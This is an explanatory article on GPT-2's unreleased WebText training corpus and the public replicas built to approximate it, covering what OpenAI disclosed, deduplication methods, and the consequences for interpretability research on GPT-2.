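# WebText and OpenWebText: what GPT-2's unreleased training data means for interpretability

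## What was WebText, and why does its absence matter for studying GPT-2?

WebText is a collection of slightly over 8 million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text, that OpenAI assembled to train GPT-2, a family of four language models it announced in February 2019. OpenAI had published all four models by the end of that year, but it never published WebText. Researchers who want to know why GPT-2 behaves as it does can therefore inspect all of its weights, but not the text it was trained on. Most of them instead use OpenWebText, a public replica that Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built in 2019 as master's students at Brown University.

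### Language models and the GPT-2 family

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. GPT-2 does this one step at a time: given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, gave it a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They built the vocabulary with byte pair encoding, a procedure that starts from the 256 possible values of a byte and keeps merging sequences that often occur together. A common word ends up as a single token and a rare surname as several. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

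p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training means running the model over a large body of text, the corpus, and adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 nats and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely options.

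Radford and colleagues trained the same design in four sizes. OpenAI first miscounted the parameters and later corrected the figures, so the smallest model appears in the literature as both "117M" and "124M". The width in the table is the number of values the model passes from one layer to the next for each token.

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters, first reported | Parameters, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
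| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 117 million | 124 million |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | 345 million | 355 million |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 1,280 | 762 million | 774 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1,542 million | about 1.5 billion |

All four models take in at most 1,024 tokens at once. The team kept 5% of WebText out of training and used it to tune each model's learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training. Even the largest model was still improving on that held-out text when they stopped.

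### The recipe

Earlier language models had mostly learned from one kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels, and Radford and colleagues wanted WebText to cover as many subjects and styles as possible. They decided against using Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages, because much of it was close to unintelligible and paying people to filter it would have cost too much. Instead, they used votes from Reddit, a discussion site where users post links to outside pages and vote each other's posts up or down. The resulting score is called karma, and OpenAI scraped every outbound link that had received at least 3. The team offered this low threshold only as a rough sign that other users had found a page interesting, educational or just funny.

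This produced 45 million links. The team extracted plain text from the web pages with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, designed to keep the article and discard menus, advertisements and other surrounding material. They then removed duplicates and applied what they described only as "some heuristic based cleaning". They also removed every Wikipedia page. Many datasets for testing language models draw on Wikipedia, and a model already trained on the same articles would have been hard to test fairly.

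The models in the paper were trained on a preliminary version of WebText that left out links created after December 2017. This version has slightly over 8 million documents totaling 40 gigabytes, so the average document is about 5,000 bytes long, or a little over a thousand tokens.

Eight million documents is less than a fifth of 45 million links, and the paper has no breakdown of the difference. The date limit may explain some of it, since the 45 million figure seems to describe WebText as a whole and the eight million figure the preliminary version. The rest were presumably dead links, pages with no usable text, duplicates, Wikipedia pages, and pages removed by the cleaning rules, but only OpenAI could supply the proportions.

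The paper gives the karma threshold, the cut-off date and the names of the two extraction programs. It doesn't explain how the team combined the two programs, how similar two pages had to be to count as duplicates, or what the cleaning rules were. Because of these gaps, and because web pages change and disappear, two people who carefully followed the procedure a year apart would build different corpora, neither identical to WebText.

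### Why the corpus is still missing

When OpenAI presented GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it wrote in *Better language models and their implications*, "We are not releasing the dataset, training code, or GPT-2 model weights." It did release the weights (the model's parameters) for the smallest version that day. OpenAI explained that people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. This is a straightforward reason for withholding a model, but it applies less clearly to web pages that were already public, and the post gives no separate reason for withholding the dataset.

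OpenAI later released the models it had withheld over concerns about misuse, but not the full WebText corpus. In May 2019 it released the medium model and a subset of WebText, the roughly 250,000 held-out documents of the WebText test sample. Nine months after the first announcement, it released the code and weights for the largest model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Copyright may have been one reason for withholding the corpus. In the notes to its released samples, OpenAI asks people who believe their work is in WebText and want it removed to write to a dedicated address. But the February post does not mention copyright, so this is a guess.

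In Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), Gokaslan attributed OpenWebText's success to OpenAI never having released WebText or the training code. Neither has been made public since. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (June 2026) still describes WebText as unreleased. *SOL* (October 2026), a paper on measuring how far apart two collections of text are, uses OpenWebText and the released WebText test documents, and lists them as separate datasets.

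Several publishers are suing OpenAI over the use of their articles in training, but the litigation has not so far made WebText public. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in June, bases its account of WebText on what OpenAI had already published. For WebText2, a successor corpus that OpenAI used for GPT-3, the complaint cites figures from a public replica, in which the newspaper counted 209,707 of its own links, or 1.23% of the sources listed.

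The publishers inspected some training data, but according to their *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), they had to do so in a tightly controlled "sandbox", on laptops that OpenAI supplied, in a single room in San Francisco. OpenAI had offered them the pretraining data "for models used for ChatGPT", which may not include GPT-2. The inspection has not given researchers a copy of WebText. The case was still open in November 2026, when Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reported that the parties had asked the judge to decide without a trial whether such training is fair use, and that the judge had admitted 56 briefs from outsiders. A ruling on fair use would not in itself require OpenAI to publish anything.

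### What interpretability researchers do with GPT-2

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model. GPT-2 small turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, which its twelve layers revise one after another, and the model computes its prediction from the final list. Researchers can record the numbers at any layer while the model processes a text, or alter them and see how the prediction changes. They hope to explain the model's behaviour in terms of parts that a person can understand.

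Researchers look for features, which are directions or units in the model's internal activity that respond to a recognizable property of the text, such as being in French or containing a quotation that is still open. Features rarely match single numbers in the list. The model appears to represent far more than 768 properties, so their directions overlap and one number contributes to many of them.

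A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling them apart. It is a small second network that takes the list of 768 numbers, which we can write as x, and rewrites it as a much longer list f, often tens of thousands of entries, in which nearly every entry is zero. From f it then builds an approximate copy x̂ of the original. In the common version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the first term penalizes a poor copy and the second penalizes activity, with λ setting the balance between them. Each entry of f is a candidate feature, and the researcher works out what it stands for by reading the passages on which it is most active.

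Researchers often use GPT-2 small for this work, mostly for practical reasons. Its weights have been free to download since February 2019, and it runs on an ordinary laptop. It is a transformer, the same basic design as much larger language models, so findings might carry over to them. Its popularity also attracts more research, because people trying a new method on it can compare their results with earlier ones.

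Interpretability research on GPT-2 eventually raises questions about the training data. If GPT-2 small has a feature for some odd string of characters, a researcher will naturally want to check how often the string occurred in training, and on what sort of page. OpenAI linked the model's behavior to its data in a February 2019 post, which reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on topics that were heavily represented in the data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and could do poorly on technical or esoteric material. Outside researchers have to infer which topics were heavily represented, while OpenAI could look them up.

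### Three corpora

A typical study of GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder involves three bodies of text. GPT-2 was trained on WebText. The autoencoder was trained on GPT-2's internal activity on another corpus, very often OpenWebText. The researcher then measured the results on a third text, such as a fresh slice of OpenWebText, the WebText test sample, or a standard benchmark like WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Feature density, the share of tokens on which a feature is active, depends on the text used to measure it, so a feature that is active on one token in a thousand in that text may be more or less common in GPT-2's training data.

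One string for which OpenAI has published an exact count shows how much the three can differ. Some benchmarks replace rare words with the marker `<UNK>`, short for "unknown". Radford and colleagues found that this marker occurs only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of WebText. That is about once every 1.5 billion bytes, and in at most 26 of the 8 million documents.

Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, which is 1.2 billion bytes at roughly four bytes per token. If the marker is as rare in OpenWebText as in WebText, the researcher should expect less than one occurrence in the whole run, and the autoencoder will almost certainly learn no feature for it. The researcher would be wrong to conclude that the marker never appeared in GPT-2's training data, though it appeared only rarely.

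In a benchmark that replaces every rare word with the unknown-word marker, the marker may appear every few lines, and any GPT-2 feature that responds to it will activate often. A researcher who concluded from this that the marker was common in training would overestimate its frequency by several orders of magnitude. GPT-2 handled such preprocessing artifacts poorly. When Radford and colleagues reversed as much of the benchmarks' preprocessing as they could, its perplexity improved by 2.5 to 5 points.

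Both measurements are correct for the text they came from, but they would lead to opposite conclusions about WebText. The count of 26 settles the question, and Radford and colleagues mention it only in passing while explaining their benchmark scores. For almost any other string there is no such count, so a researcher has to estimate one from a replica.

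## What has OpenAI revealed about WebText?

OpenAI has published some statistics about WebText, scattered through the GPT-2 paper, along with a list of the websites that supplied the most links and a sample of documents it kept out of training. GPT-2's creators have also told other researchers roughly how long they trained it, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, provides some indirect evidence. These sources exactly answer a few narrow questions about the training data.

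### Where the pages came from

OpenAI's November 2019 model card for GPT-2, a short public description of the model, links to a list of the 1,000 most frequent domains in WebText, with a count for each. The card itself lists the top fifteen. *What's in my AI?* (Thompson, 2022) tabulates the counts for the top fifty in millions, rounded to two decimal places.

| Rank | Domain | Entries |
|---|---|---|
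| 1 | Google | 1.54 million |
| 2 | Archive | 0.60 million |
| 3 | Blogspot | 0.46 million |
| 4 | GitHub | 0.41 million |
| 5 | The New York Times | 0.33 million |
| 6 | WordPress | 0.32 million |
| 7 | The Washington Post | 0.32 million |
| 8 | Wikia | 0.31 million |
| 9 | BBC | 0.31 million |
| 10 | The Guardian | 0.25 million |

These entries are probably links, and many of them never became documents. The top fifty domains add up to 9.3 million entries, more than the 8 million documents in the corpus. Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, ranks 36th with about 80,000 entries, although OpenAI removed pages that were not in English, so OpenAI seems to have made the list before filtering by language. But it had apparently dropped some sites already, because Wikipedia, YouTube and the image host Imgur are missing from the top fifty even though Reddit users link to them constantly.

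The New York Times's share of WebText depends on whether the list counts the links OpenAI collected or the documents it kept. The *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026), a marked-up version of the Times's complaint against OpenAI, gives 333,160 entries for the newspaper's site. That is 0.7% of the 45 million links, but it would be 4.2% of the 8 million documents if each entry were a document. If the entries are links and OpenAI kept them at the average rate, 8 in 45, about 59,000 of the newspaper's articles ended up in the training corpus. The real number is probably higher, because a news article has more usable text than most things people link to on Reddit.

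Google is harder still to interpret, since a Google link may lead to a map or a page of search results with almost no text. Thompson estimates that Google contributed 514 million tokens by assuming that every link contributed the same number, but there is no good reason to expect that. His assumed total of 15 billion tokens for WebText also looks too high, since 40 gigabytes at roughly four bytes per token is about 10 billion. The list is good evidence that a site was a large source of links, and it is useful for checking a replica, but it doesn't show how much of the text came from each site.

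According to the model card, OpenAI also blocked some subreddits (forums within Reddit) because they contained sexually explicit or otherwise offensive material, but it did not name them. The block applied to the subreddit where someone posted a link, so a page could presumably still get in if someone had also posted it in a subreddit that wasn't blocked.

### The released documents

The WebText test sample is the only large body of WebText that outsiders can read. OpenAI released it to help researchers build detectors, programs that distinguish human writing from machine writing. A detector has to learn from examples of both, so OpenAI published 250,000 WebText documents alongside text from each of the four GPT-2 models. Each model generated 250,000 samples using its full probability distribution and another 250,000 using only the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

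The file names are misleading. OpenAI divided the material into files marked "train", "valid" and "test", and the largest WebText file is `webtext.train.jsonl`. Here, "train" refers to training a detector. The documents come from the WebText test set, while OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the WebText training set. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/gpt-2-output-dataset issues and pull requests*, an index of users' questions about these files, includes one about whether `webtext.train.jsonl` contains WebText training data. That question was still open when the index recorded it.

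GPT-2 trained on neither `webtext.train.jsonl` nor `webtext.test.jsonl`, so comparing its loss on the two files cannot show whether it gives a lower loss to documents it trained on. A researcher who assumed that the first file held training documents and the second held unseen ones would find no difference, and might wrongly conclude that training on a document leaves no measurable trace in the model.

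In its notes on the release, OpenAI gives no document lengths and doesn't say whether it cut long pages short. (The phrase "no truncation" in the notes refers to how the models chose their tokens.) OpenAI would have had a reason to cut them at GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, because a detector could recognize human writing by length alone if the human documents were longer than anything the model produced. A researcher can check this by counting the tokens in each document, since a large number with exactly 1,024 would be a clear sign of cutting. The total size can also be checked, since 250,000 complete documents at WebText's average of about 5,000 bytes should come to about 1.25 gigabytes. If the documents are cut, material that tends to appear late in long pages, such as reference lists and comment threads, will be rarer in the sample than in WebText.

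It is also unclear how the sample relates to the 5% of WebText on which the GPT-2 team tuned the learning rate. Five percent of 8 million is 400,000 documents, so that portion is large enough to include the sample. Any overlap would hardly matter, because the learning rate is a single setting and tuning it could not have put the documents' contents into the model.

Overlapping text is a more serious problem. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI removed duplicates by comparing whole documents. If two newspapers printed the same agency story under different headlines, the two copies could therefore have ended up on opposite sides of the split. GPT-2 may have trained on some paragraphs that also appear in the sample, even though it did not train on the sample's documents.

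With that reservation, the sample is the best available evidence of what WebText was like. OpenAI collected and cleaned these pages in the same way as the training documents, whereas a replica's pages may have been collected or cleaned differently. But the sample is only about 3% of the corpus, which is too small to provide much evidence about rare strings.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's researchers could search the entire corpus, and they published several results besides the 26 occurrences of the unknown-word marker. For example, Radford and colleagues ran a language detector over WebText and found about 10 megabytes of French, or one byte in every 4,000. They were surprised that GPT-2 could translate from French, because they had deliberately removed non-English web pages. They mention this removal only in their discussion of translation, not in their main description of WebText.

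Some of this French appears in English pages, in quotations that the writer then translates. The paper includes six such passages from the training set, one of them about a Canadian election candidate's deleted post. The passages are short, but they are rare examples of text that OpenAI has publicly identified as GPT-2 training data.

Radford and colleagues also measured how much of the standard benchmarks appeared in GPT-2's training data. They converted the text to lower case, removed punctuation, and compared 8-grams, which are sequences of eight consecutive words. They stored WebText's billions of 8-grams in Bloom filters, which record a set of items compactly without keeping the items themselves.

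A Bloom filter starts as a long row of m bits, all set to 0. To add an 8-gram, the program puts it through k different hash functions, each of which turns the text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an 8-gram later, it computes the same k positions. If any of those bits is still 0, the 8-gram was never added. If they are all 1, it probably was, but other 8-grams may happen to have set the same bits. After n additions, the chance of such a false match is approximately

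p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

The GPT-2 team kept the chance of a false positive below 1 in 100 million. This takes about 38 bits per 8-gram with the optimal number of hash functions, 27. Storing eight English words as plain text would take roughly ten times the space. As a check, the team looked up a million generated strings and got no matches. That test can only rule out error rates above about 3 in a million, but a comparison in percentages needs far less accuracy.

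They then calculated what share of each benchmark's 8-grams the filter contained, and made the same comparison with the benchmark's own training data.

| Benchmark test set | Type of text | Also in WebText training set | Also in benchmark's own training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | News | 0.88% | 2.67% |
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia | 1.63% | 0.66% |
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia | 2.42% | 9.09% |
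| text8 | Wikipedia | 3.94% | 2.34% |
| enwik8 | Wikipedia | 6.31% | 7.50% |
| One Billion Word | News | 3.75% | 13.19% |

The benchmarks' test sets overlap with WebText by 3.2% on average, compared with 5.9% for their own training data. OpenAI took this as evidence that GPT-2 had not earned its scores by memorizing the tests. In the four Wikipedia rows, between 1.6% and 6.3% of the test sets' 8-grams also appear in WebText, even though it has no Wikipedia pages. Radford and colleagues read through the matches and found that many were common phrases, but many longer ones came from duplicated text. Other websites copy from Wikipedia and Wikipedia quotes other websites, so researchers can't assume that a passage from a Wikipedia article was absent from GPT-2's training data.

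OpenAI reported whether a few particular texts were in WebText. *The Jungle Book* was, so the team did not use the test set of the Children's Book Test, a benchmark that includes the book. About 15% of the news documents in CoQA, a set of questions about short texts, were also in WebText. The CoQA questions were not, because CoQA's creators released them after WebText's cut-off date. Ten of the 273 problems in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, shared an 8-gram with WebText. Two of these were spurious matches, and only one problem appeared in a context that gave away the answer.

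Outsiders can't extend these results, because OpenAI did not release the filters. Even with the filters, they could only check whether an 8-gram occurred, not how often, because an 8-gram sets the same bits whether it appears on one page or a hundred thousand.

### How long GPT-2 trained

OpenAI did not publish how long it trained GPT-2. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the page from which most researchers download GPT-2 small, says that the duration and exact details of training were not disclosed. The only figure comes from Carlini and colleagues, who write that training lasted approximately 12 epochs, or complete passes over the data. They cite "Personal communication with the GPT-2 authors" in a footnote.

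The figure is probably about right, since it came from the people who trained the model, and two of Carlini's co-authors worked at OpenAI. But it is rounded and secondhand, and Carlini and colleagues do not make clear whether it applies to every size of GPT-2. They use "GPT-2" mainly for the largest model, while interpretability researchers mostly study the smallest.

If the footnote does apply to GPT-2 small, the model made 12 passes over roughly 10 billion tokens, processing about 120 billion in total. The GPT-2 paper gives a batch size of 512, which is the number of sequences processed before each parameter update. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, training would have taken around 230,000 updates. A string that occurs once in the corpus would have been processed about 12 times, and the unknown-word marker, which occurs 26 times, about 300 times. Estimates of how often GPT-2 processed a string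 in training therefore depend on this footnote as well as on the string's count in the corpus, but the relative frequency of two strings does not depend on the footnote, because the number of passes multiplies both counts equally.

Although GPT-2 trained on the data 12 times, it did only slightly better on it than on new text. Carlini and colleagues reported that the average training loss was only about 10% below the test loss for every size of the model. For the same study, however, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-2 had reproduced hundreds of passages from its training data word for word.

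Nobody outside OpenAI knows the order of the documents in GPT-2's training, or whether that order changed between epochs. It's also unclear how OpenAI fitted pages of different lengths into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Carlini and colleagues describe each web page as a single training example, but a page longer than 1,024 tokens can't fit into one sequence. OpenAI must have split such pages or cut them off, and if it cut them off, GPT-2 wasn't trained on the rest.

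OpenAI also released only the finished weights of each GPT-2 model, without checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers usually compare checkpoints to learn when a model acquires an ability. Even a complete copy of WebText would not show when in training a particular feature formed.

### Clues in the tokenizer

GPT-2's tokenizer has been public since February 2019, and it preserves some information about the text OpenAI built it from. Byte pair encoding repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, and the tokenizer lists these merges in order, so the list is in effect a ranking of what was common in that text.

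Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, found a way to work backwards from this list to the mixture of text behind it. Suppose the text was part books and part web pages, with books making up an unknown share α. Pair A occurs 50 times per million bytes in books and 20 times in web pages, while pair B occurs 30 times in books and 40 times in web pages. If the tokenizer merged A before B, A must have been at least as frequent overall:

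50α + 20(1 − α) ≥ 30α + 40(1 − α)

This simplifies to α ≥ 0.5, so books made up at least half of the text. One comparison only sets a limit, but a tokenizer with tens of thousands of merges provides a great many comparisons. Hayase and colleagues collect sample texts of each kind and count the pairs after every merge. They then use linear programming, a standard method for problems with many such inequalities, to find the mixture that violates the inequalities least.

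They estimate that 99.1% of GPT-2's training text was English, which fits OpenAI's account of removing other languages. They also estimate that 83.6% was web text and 15.4% was books. The share of books surprised them, because OpenAI had not deliberately included any in WebText. They point out that Radford and colleagues did find books there, and suggest that there may have been many more.

There are at least two other explanations. One is that OpenAI may have built the tokenizer from text other than GPT-2's training data, since the GPT-2 paper describes the procedure without naming the text. Hayase and colleagues suspect the same of Meta's LLaMA. Books appear to make up 23.1% of the text used to build its tokenizer, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data.

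The method may also mistake other kinds of writing for books. When Hayase and colleagues tested it on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures, it recovered the shares of five languages to within about two hundredths of a percentage point. With five kinds of text, such as books, web pages and code, the typical error was over one percentage point, because different kinds of English use much the same words. In a test on ten languages, errors grew more than a hundredfold when the sample texts came from Wikipedia but the tokenizers had been trained on web pages. For GPT-2, the web samples came from Common Crawl, which OpenAI had rejected as too messy. Articles that Reddit users voted for are probably more carefully edited than the average Common Crawl page, and their wording may be more like that of books.

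The WebText test sample can be used to check this estimate. If books made up 15.4% of WebText, they would total about 6 gigabytes, or 12,000 books of half a megabyte each. The sample, a random 3% of the corpus, should then contain several hundred of them, or at least their opening pages if OpenAI cut the documents short. If a search found only a handful, the books in the estimate would more likely have come from a separate tokenizer corpus or from an error in the method.

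## How were OpenWebText and the other replicas built?

Gokaslan and Cohen built OpenWebText in early 2019 to train OpenGPT-2, their copy of the largest GPT-2 model. Neither had worked on language models before. They followed OpenAI's description of WebText, but it was incomplete, and they tried several times to reach the GPT-2 team with questions about the model without success. They therefore had to guess many of the details, and OpenWebText may differ from WebText wherever they guessed wrong.

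### The OpenWebText pipeline

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes most of the steps in building OpenWebText, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"* gives their order. The links came from Pushshift, an independent archive that published monthly files of everything posted on Reddit. Gokaslan and Cohen write that they kept links with "more than 3 up-votes", while OpenAI's threshold was at least 3 karma. This may only be loose wording, but taken literally, "more than 3" would exclude links with a score of exactly 3. Scores also change as people vote, and Pushshift and OpenAI probably recorded them at different times.

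Next, they removed repeated links and links to files unlikely to contain usable text, such as videos, PDFs and style sheets. OpenAI had published no rule about file types. They also removed Wikipedia pages, as OpenAI had, but couldn't find out whether the two filters matched. OpenAI had also blocked links from some subreddits, but the model card that mentions this came out months after OpenWebText. Gokaslan and Cohen describe no such block, so OpenWebText probably includes some pages that OpenAI deliberately left out.

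They shuffled the remaining links, divided them among several machines and downloaded the pages. They extracted the text with Newspaper, one of the two programs OpenAI had named, but did not use the other, Dragnet. Extraction programs can differ in whether they keep a caption or a reader's comment as part of an article, so the two teams could have produced different documents from the same page.

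They then used fastText, a text classifier from Facebook, to discard pages that were not in English. OpenAI had reported removing such pages but had not explained how. A classifier that assigns one language to a whole page will normally keep an English article containing a few lines of French, which seems to be how some of the French in WebText survived.

The last two steps stand in for OpenAI's unexplained "heuristic based cleaning" and use thresholds that OpenAI had not specified. Gokaslan and Cohen removed near-duplicates, which they defined as documents whose sets of 5-grams had a similarity above 0.5. They then removed documents with fewer than 128 tokens, because short documents tended to be less coherent.

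The length limit turned out to be too high. When OpenAI later released the WebText test sample, Gokaslan and colleagues found that its documents ranged from 40 to 1,024 GPT-2 tokens. WebText therefore contains short pages that OpenWebText lacks. The gap between the two minimum lengths is probably a little larger than the difference in token counts, because Gokaslan and Cohen did not count in GPT-2 tokens, and GPT-2 often splits a word into several tokens.

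The sample also does not represent WebText's full range of lengths, since its maximum is 1,024 tokens. Documents in WebText average over 1,000 tokens and many are much shorter, so some are almost certainly longer than 1,024. OpenAI must have either cut the long documents or left them out of the sample.

### How to find near-duplicates

If two newspapers edit the same news agency story differently, a program that looks only for exact copies will keep both versions. Finding such near-duplicates requires measuring how much two documents overlap.

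The usual measure is Jaccard similarity. The program breaks each document into 5-grams, which in this example are sequences of five consecutive words, and ignores repeats. It then divides the number of 5-grams that the two documents share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose document A is "The mayor opened the new bridge on Monday morning" and document B is the same sentence with "Tuesday" instead of "Monday". Each contains five 5-grams. Together they have seven distinct 5-grams and share three of them, so their similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43.

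In this example, changing one word brings the similarity below 0.5 only because the documents are so short. In a long article, an isolated change affects just five 5-grams, so an editor would have to change about one word in every 15 to bring the similarity down to 0.5. Adding a comment thread as long as the article to one of two identical copies would also lower their similarity to about 0.5.

MinHash estimates this similarity without storing every 5-gram. It uses hash functions, each of which assigns every 5-gram a number that looks random but is always the same for that 5-gram. For each hash function, the program stores only the smallest number assigned to any of a document's 5-grams. The table shows an example with two invented hash functions.

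| 5-gram | Found in | First hash | Second hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| the mayor opened the new | A and B | 52 | 25 |
| mayor opened the new bridge | A and B | 17 | 63 |
| opened the new bridge on | A and B | 88 | 4 |
| the new bridge on Monday | A | 34 | 90 |
| new bridge on Monday morning | A | 71 | 41 |
| the new bridge on Tuesday | B | 9 | 12 |
| new bridge on Tuesday morning | B | 60 | 77 |
| **Smallest number in A** | | **17** | **4** |
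| **Smallest number in B** | | **9** | **4** |

The smallest numbers differ under the first hash function and match under the second. Each of the seven 5-grams is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two documents' smallest numbers match only when that 5-gram is one of the three they share. The chance of a match is therefore 3/7, the same as the Jaccard similarity. A program can estimate the similarity by using many hash functions and counting the matches. With k functions and a true similarity of J, the typical error is √(J(1 − J)/k), or about 0.16 when k is 10 and J is 0.5.

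MinHash makes each comparison quick, but 8 million documents form 32 trillion pairs. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) were de-duplicating both their replica, OpenWebText2, which had about twice as many documents, and a large part of Common Crawl. In *The Pile*, they estimated that comparing every pair would take several hundred thousand years.

Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of these comparisons. The program divides each document's list of smallest numbers into b bands of r numbers each. If two documents have identical numbers throughout at least one band, the program flags them as possible duplicates, and it never compares the other pairs. A pair with similarity J matches on a given band with probability J^r, so the chance that the program flags it is

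P = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b

The middle column of the table shows the result if a program splits the ten hash functions that Gao and colleagues used for OpenWebText2 into five bands of two. The last column uses the setting that Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) chose for a target similarity of 0.7 in *Essential-Web v1.0*.

| True similarity | Chance of flagging, 5 bands of 2 | Chance of flagging, 14 bands of 9 |
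|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 44% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

With only ten hash functions, the program will miss a quarter of pairs with a similarity of 0.5 and, unless it checks the flagged pairs more carefully, treat over a third of pairs with a similarity of 0.3 as duplicates. Gokaslan and Cohen did not report how many hash functions they used or whether they made such a check. OpenWebText's threshold of 0.5 may therefore be only approximate, and a second run with different hash functions could have removed different documents.

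They also write that they removed "all documents" above the threshold, which could mean every copy or every copy but one. The usual practice is to keep one. If they kept none, a story that ran in fifty newspapers might be missing from OpenWebText.

A threshold of 0.5 is lower than those in some later projects. *Megatron-LM* (2019) used 0.7 on a mixture of datasets that included OpenWebText, and *OPT* (2022) used 0.95. Gao and colleagues found that 28% of the documents in OpenWebText2 were duplicates at a threshold of 0.5. If the rate was similar for OpenWebText, deduplication removed about 3 million documents from it. Some were presumably exact copies, which OpenAI would have removed too.

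It isn't clear whether OpenAI also removed near-duplicates from WebText. Carlini and colleagues reported only that OpenAI had compared whole documents. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI later used MinHash with ten hash functions on the data for GPT-3. If OpenAI removed only exact copies from WebText, then text that many sites reprint with small changes would be more common in WebText than in OpenWebText.

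### The finished corpus and its dates

OpenWebText has 8,013,769 documents and 39.8 billion bytes of text, which Hugging Face rounds to 38 GB in binary units or 40 GB in decimal ones. In *OpenWebText*, a repackaged version of the corpus, sytelus counts 9,040,017,095 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer. That is an average of 1,128 tokens per document and 4.4 bytes per token. At 4.4 bytes per token, WebText's 40 GB would be about 9.1 billion tokens, fewer than the 10 billion estimated with the usual rule of four bytes per token.

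WebText and OpenWebText are almost exactly the same size, but that is weak evidence that they contain the same documents. Gokaslan and Cohen knew OpenAI's totals and don't say whether they chose their thresholds with those totals in mind. Even if they didn't, two pipelines can easily select different pages and end up with the same number.

The Hugging Face version contains only the text of each document, without the page's address, the subreddit where someone posted it or the date of the post. Without the addresses, it's hard to compare OpenWebText directly with OpenAI's list of the most frequent domains.

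The links probably run from 2005, when Pushshift's archive begins, to December 2017. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* says OpenWebText's coverage ends in December 2017, matching OpenAI's cut-off, but Gokaslan and Cohen's own account doesn't mention an end date. *WebText Background* also says their original code was unavailable, so researchers can't check the date in the code.

Gokaslan and Cohen do not give download dates either, but the downloads probably took place within about eleven weeks. They presumably started after OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, and they released OpenWebText before OpenAI published the WebText test sample. OpenAI created the repository for that sample on 3 May 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms.

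OpenAI must have downloaded its pages before Gokaslan and Cohen did, since it had already trained GPT-2 by February 2019. By the time Gokaslan and Cohen downloaded theirs, even the newest links were more than a year old. Some pages would have disappeared by then, and others would have gained comments or corrections. OpenWebText can therefore contain text about events in 2018 or early 2019, even if all its links were posted in 2017 or earlier.

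### Other replicas

On 18 February 2019, four days after OpenAI's announcement, Joshua Peterson created a public repository for rebuilding WebText, according to Ecosyste.ms. His program reads Pushshift's monthly files, keeps links with at least 3 karma, removes duplicates and downloads the pages in parallel. It can extract text with Newspaper or another program, Beautiful Soup. Gokaslan and Cohen modified a different public scraper, written by a programmer with the username eukaryote31. The early projects shared code with each other. In *OpenWebText*, a copy of one of these projects, shevisj thanks Peterson for the download code.

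Several of these projects used the name OpenWebText, which can cause confusion. *Know thy corpus!* (Sharoff, 2020) analyzed an "OpenWebText" of about 8.65 million documents and 8.7 billion words, and linked to Peterson's program as its source. That corpus has about 640,000 more documents than Gokaslan and Cohen's. The paper also found enough Spanish in it to put words such as "la" among the thousand most frequent. A researcher who wants to reproduce a result on "OpenWebText" should first check whether the corpus has 8,013,769 documents, the number in Gokaslan and Cohen's version.

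In 2020 EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, built a larger replica called OpenWebText2, which covers Reddit submissions from 2005 to April 2020. According to OpenWebText2's *Dataset Replication*, the team extracted links from Pushshift's files and downloaded the pages over several weeks, waiting up to 30 seconds for each. They used only Newspaper, to stay consistent with OpenWebText, and then removed near-duplicates and pages with low Reddit scores. Unlike the two earlier corpora, OpenWebText2 includes pages in any language.

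EleutherAI also calculated scores differently. For OpenWebText2, it added up the scores of all posts that shared a link. According to OpenWebText2's documentation, OpenAI checked each post's score separately for WebText. A page posted twice with a score of 2 each time would therefore pass only in OpenWebText2, while a page with scores of 5 and −4 would pass only in WebText.

The main version has 17,103,059 documents and 65.86 GB of text. The project's code counts characters, some of which take more than one byte, so the actual size is about 67.4 billion bytes. Gao and colleagues' figure for tokens per byte implies about 16.4 billion GPT-2 tokens. A raw version has 69,547,149 documents, including near-duplicates and low-scoring pages.

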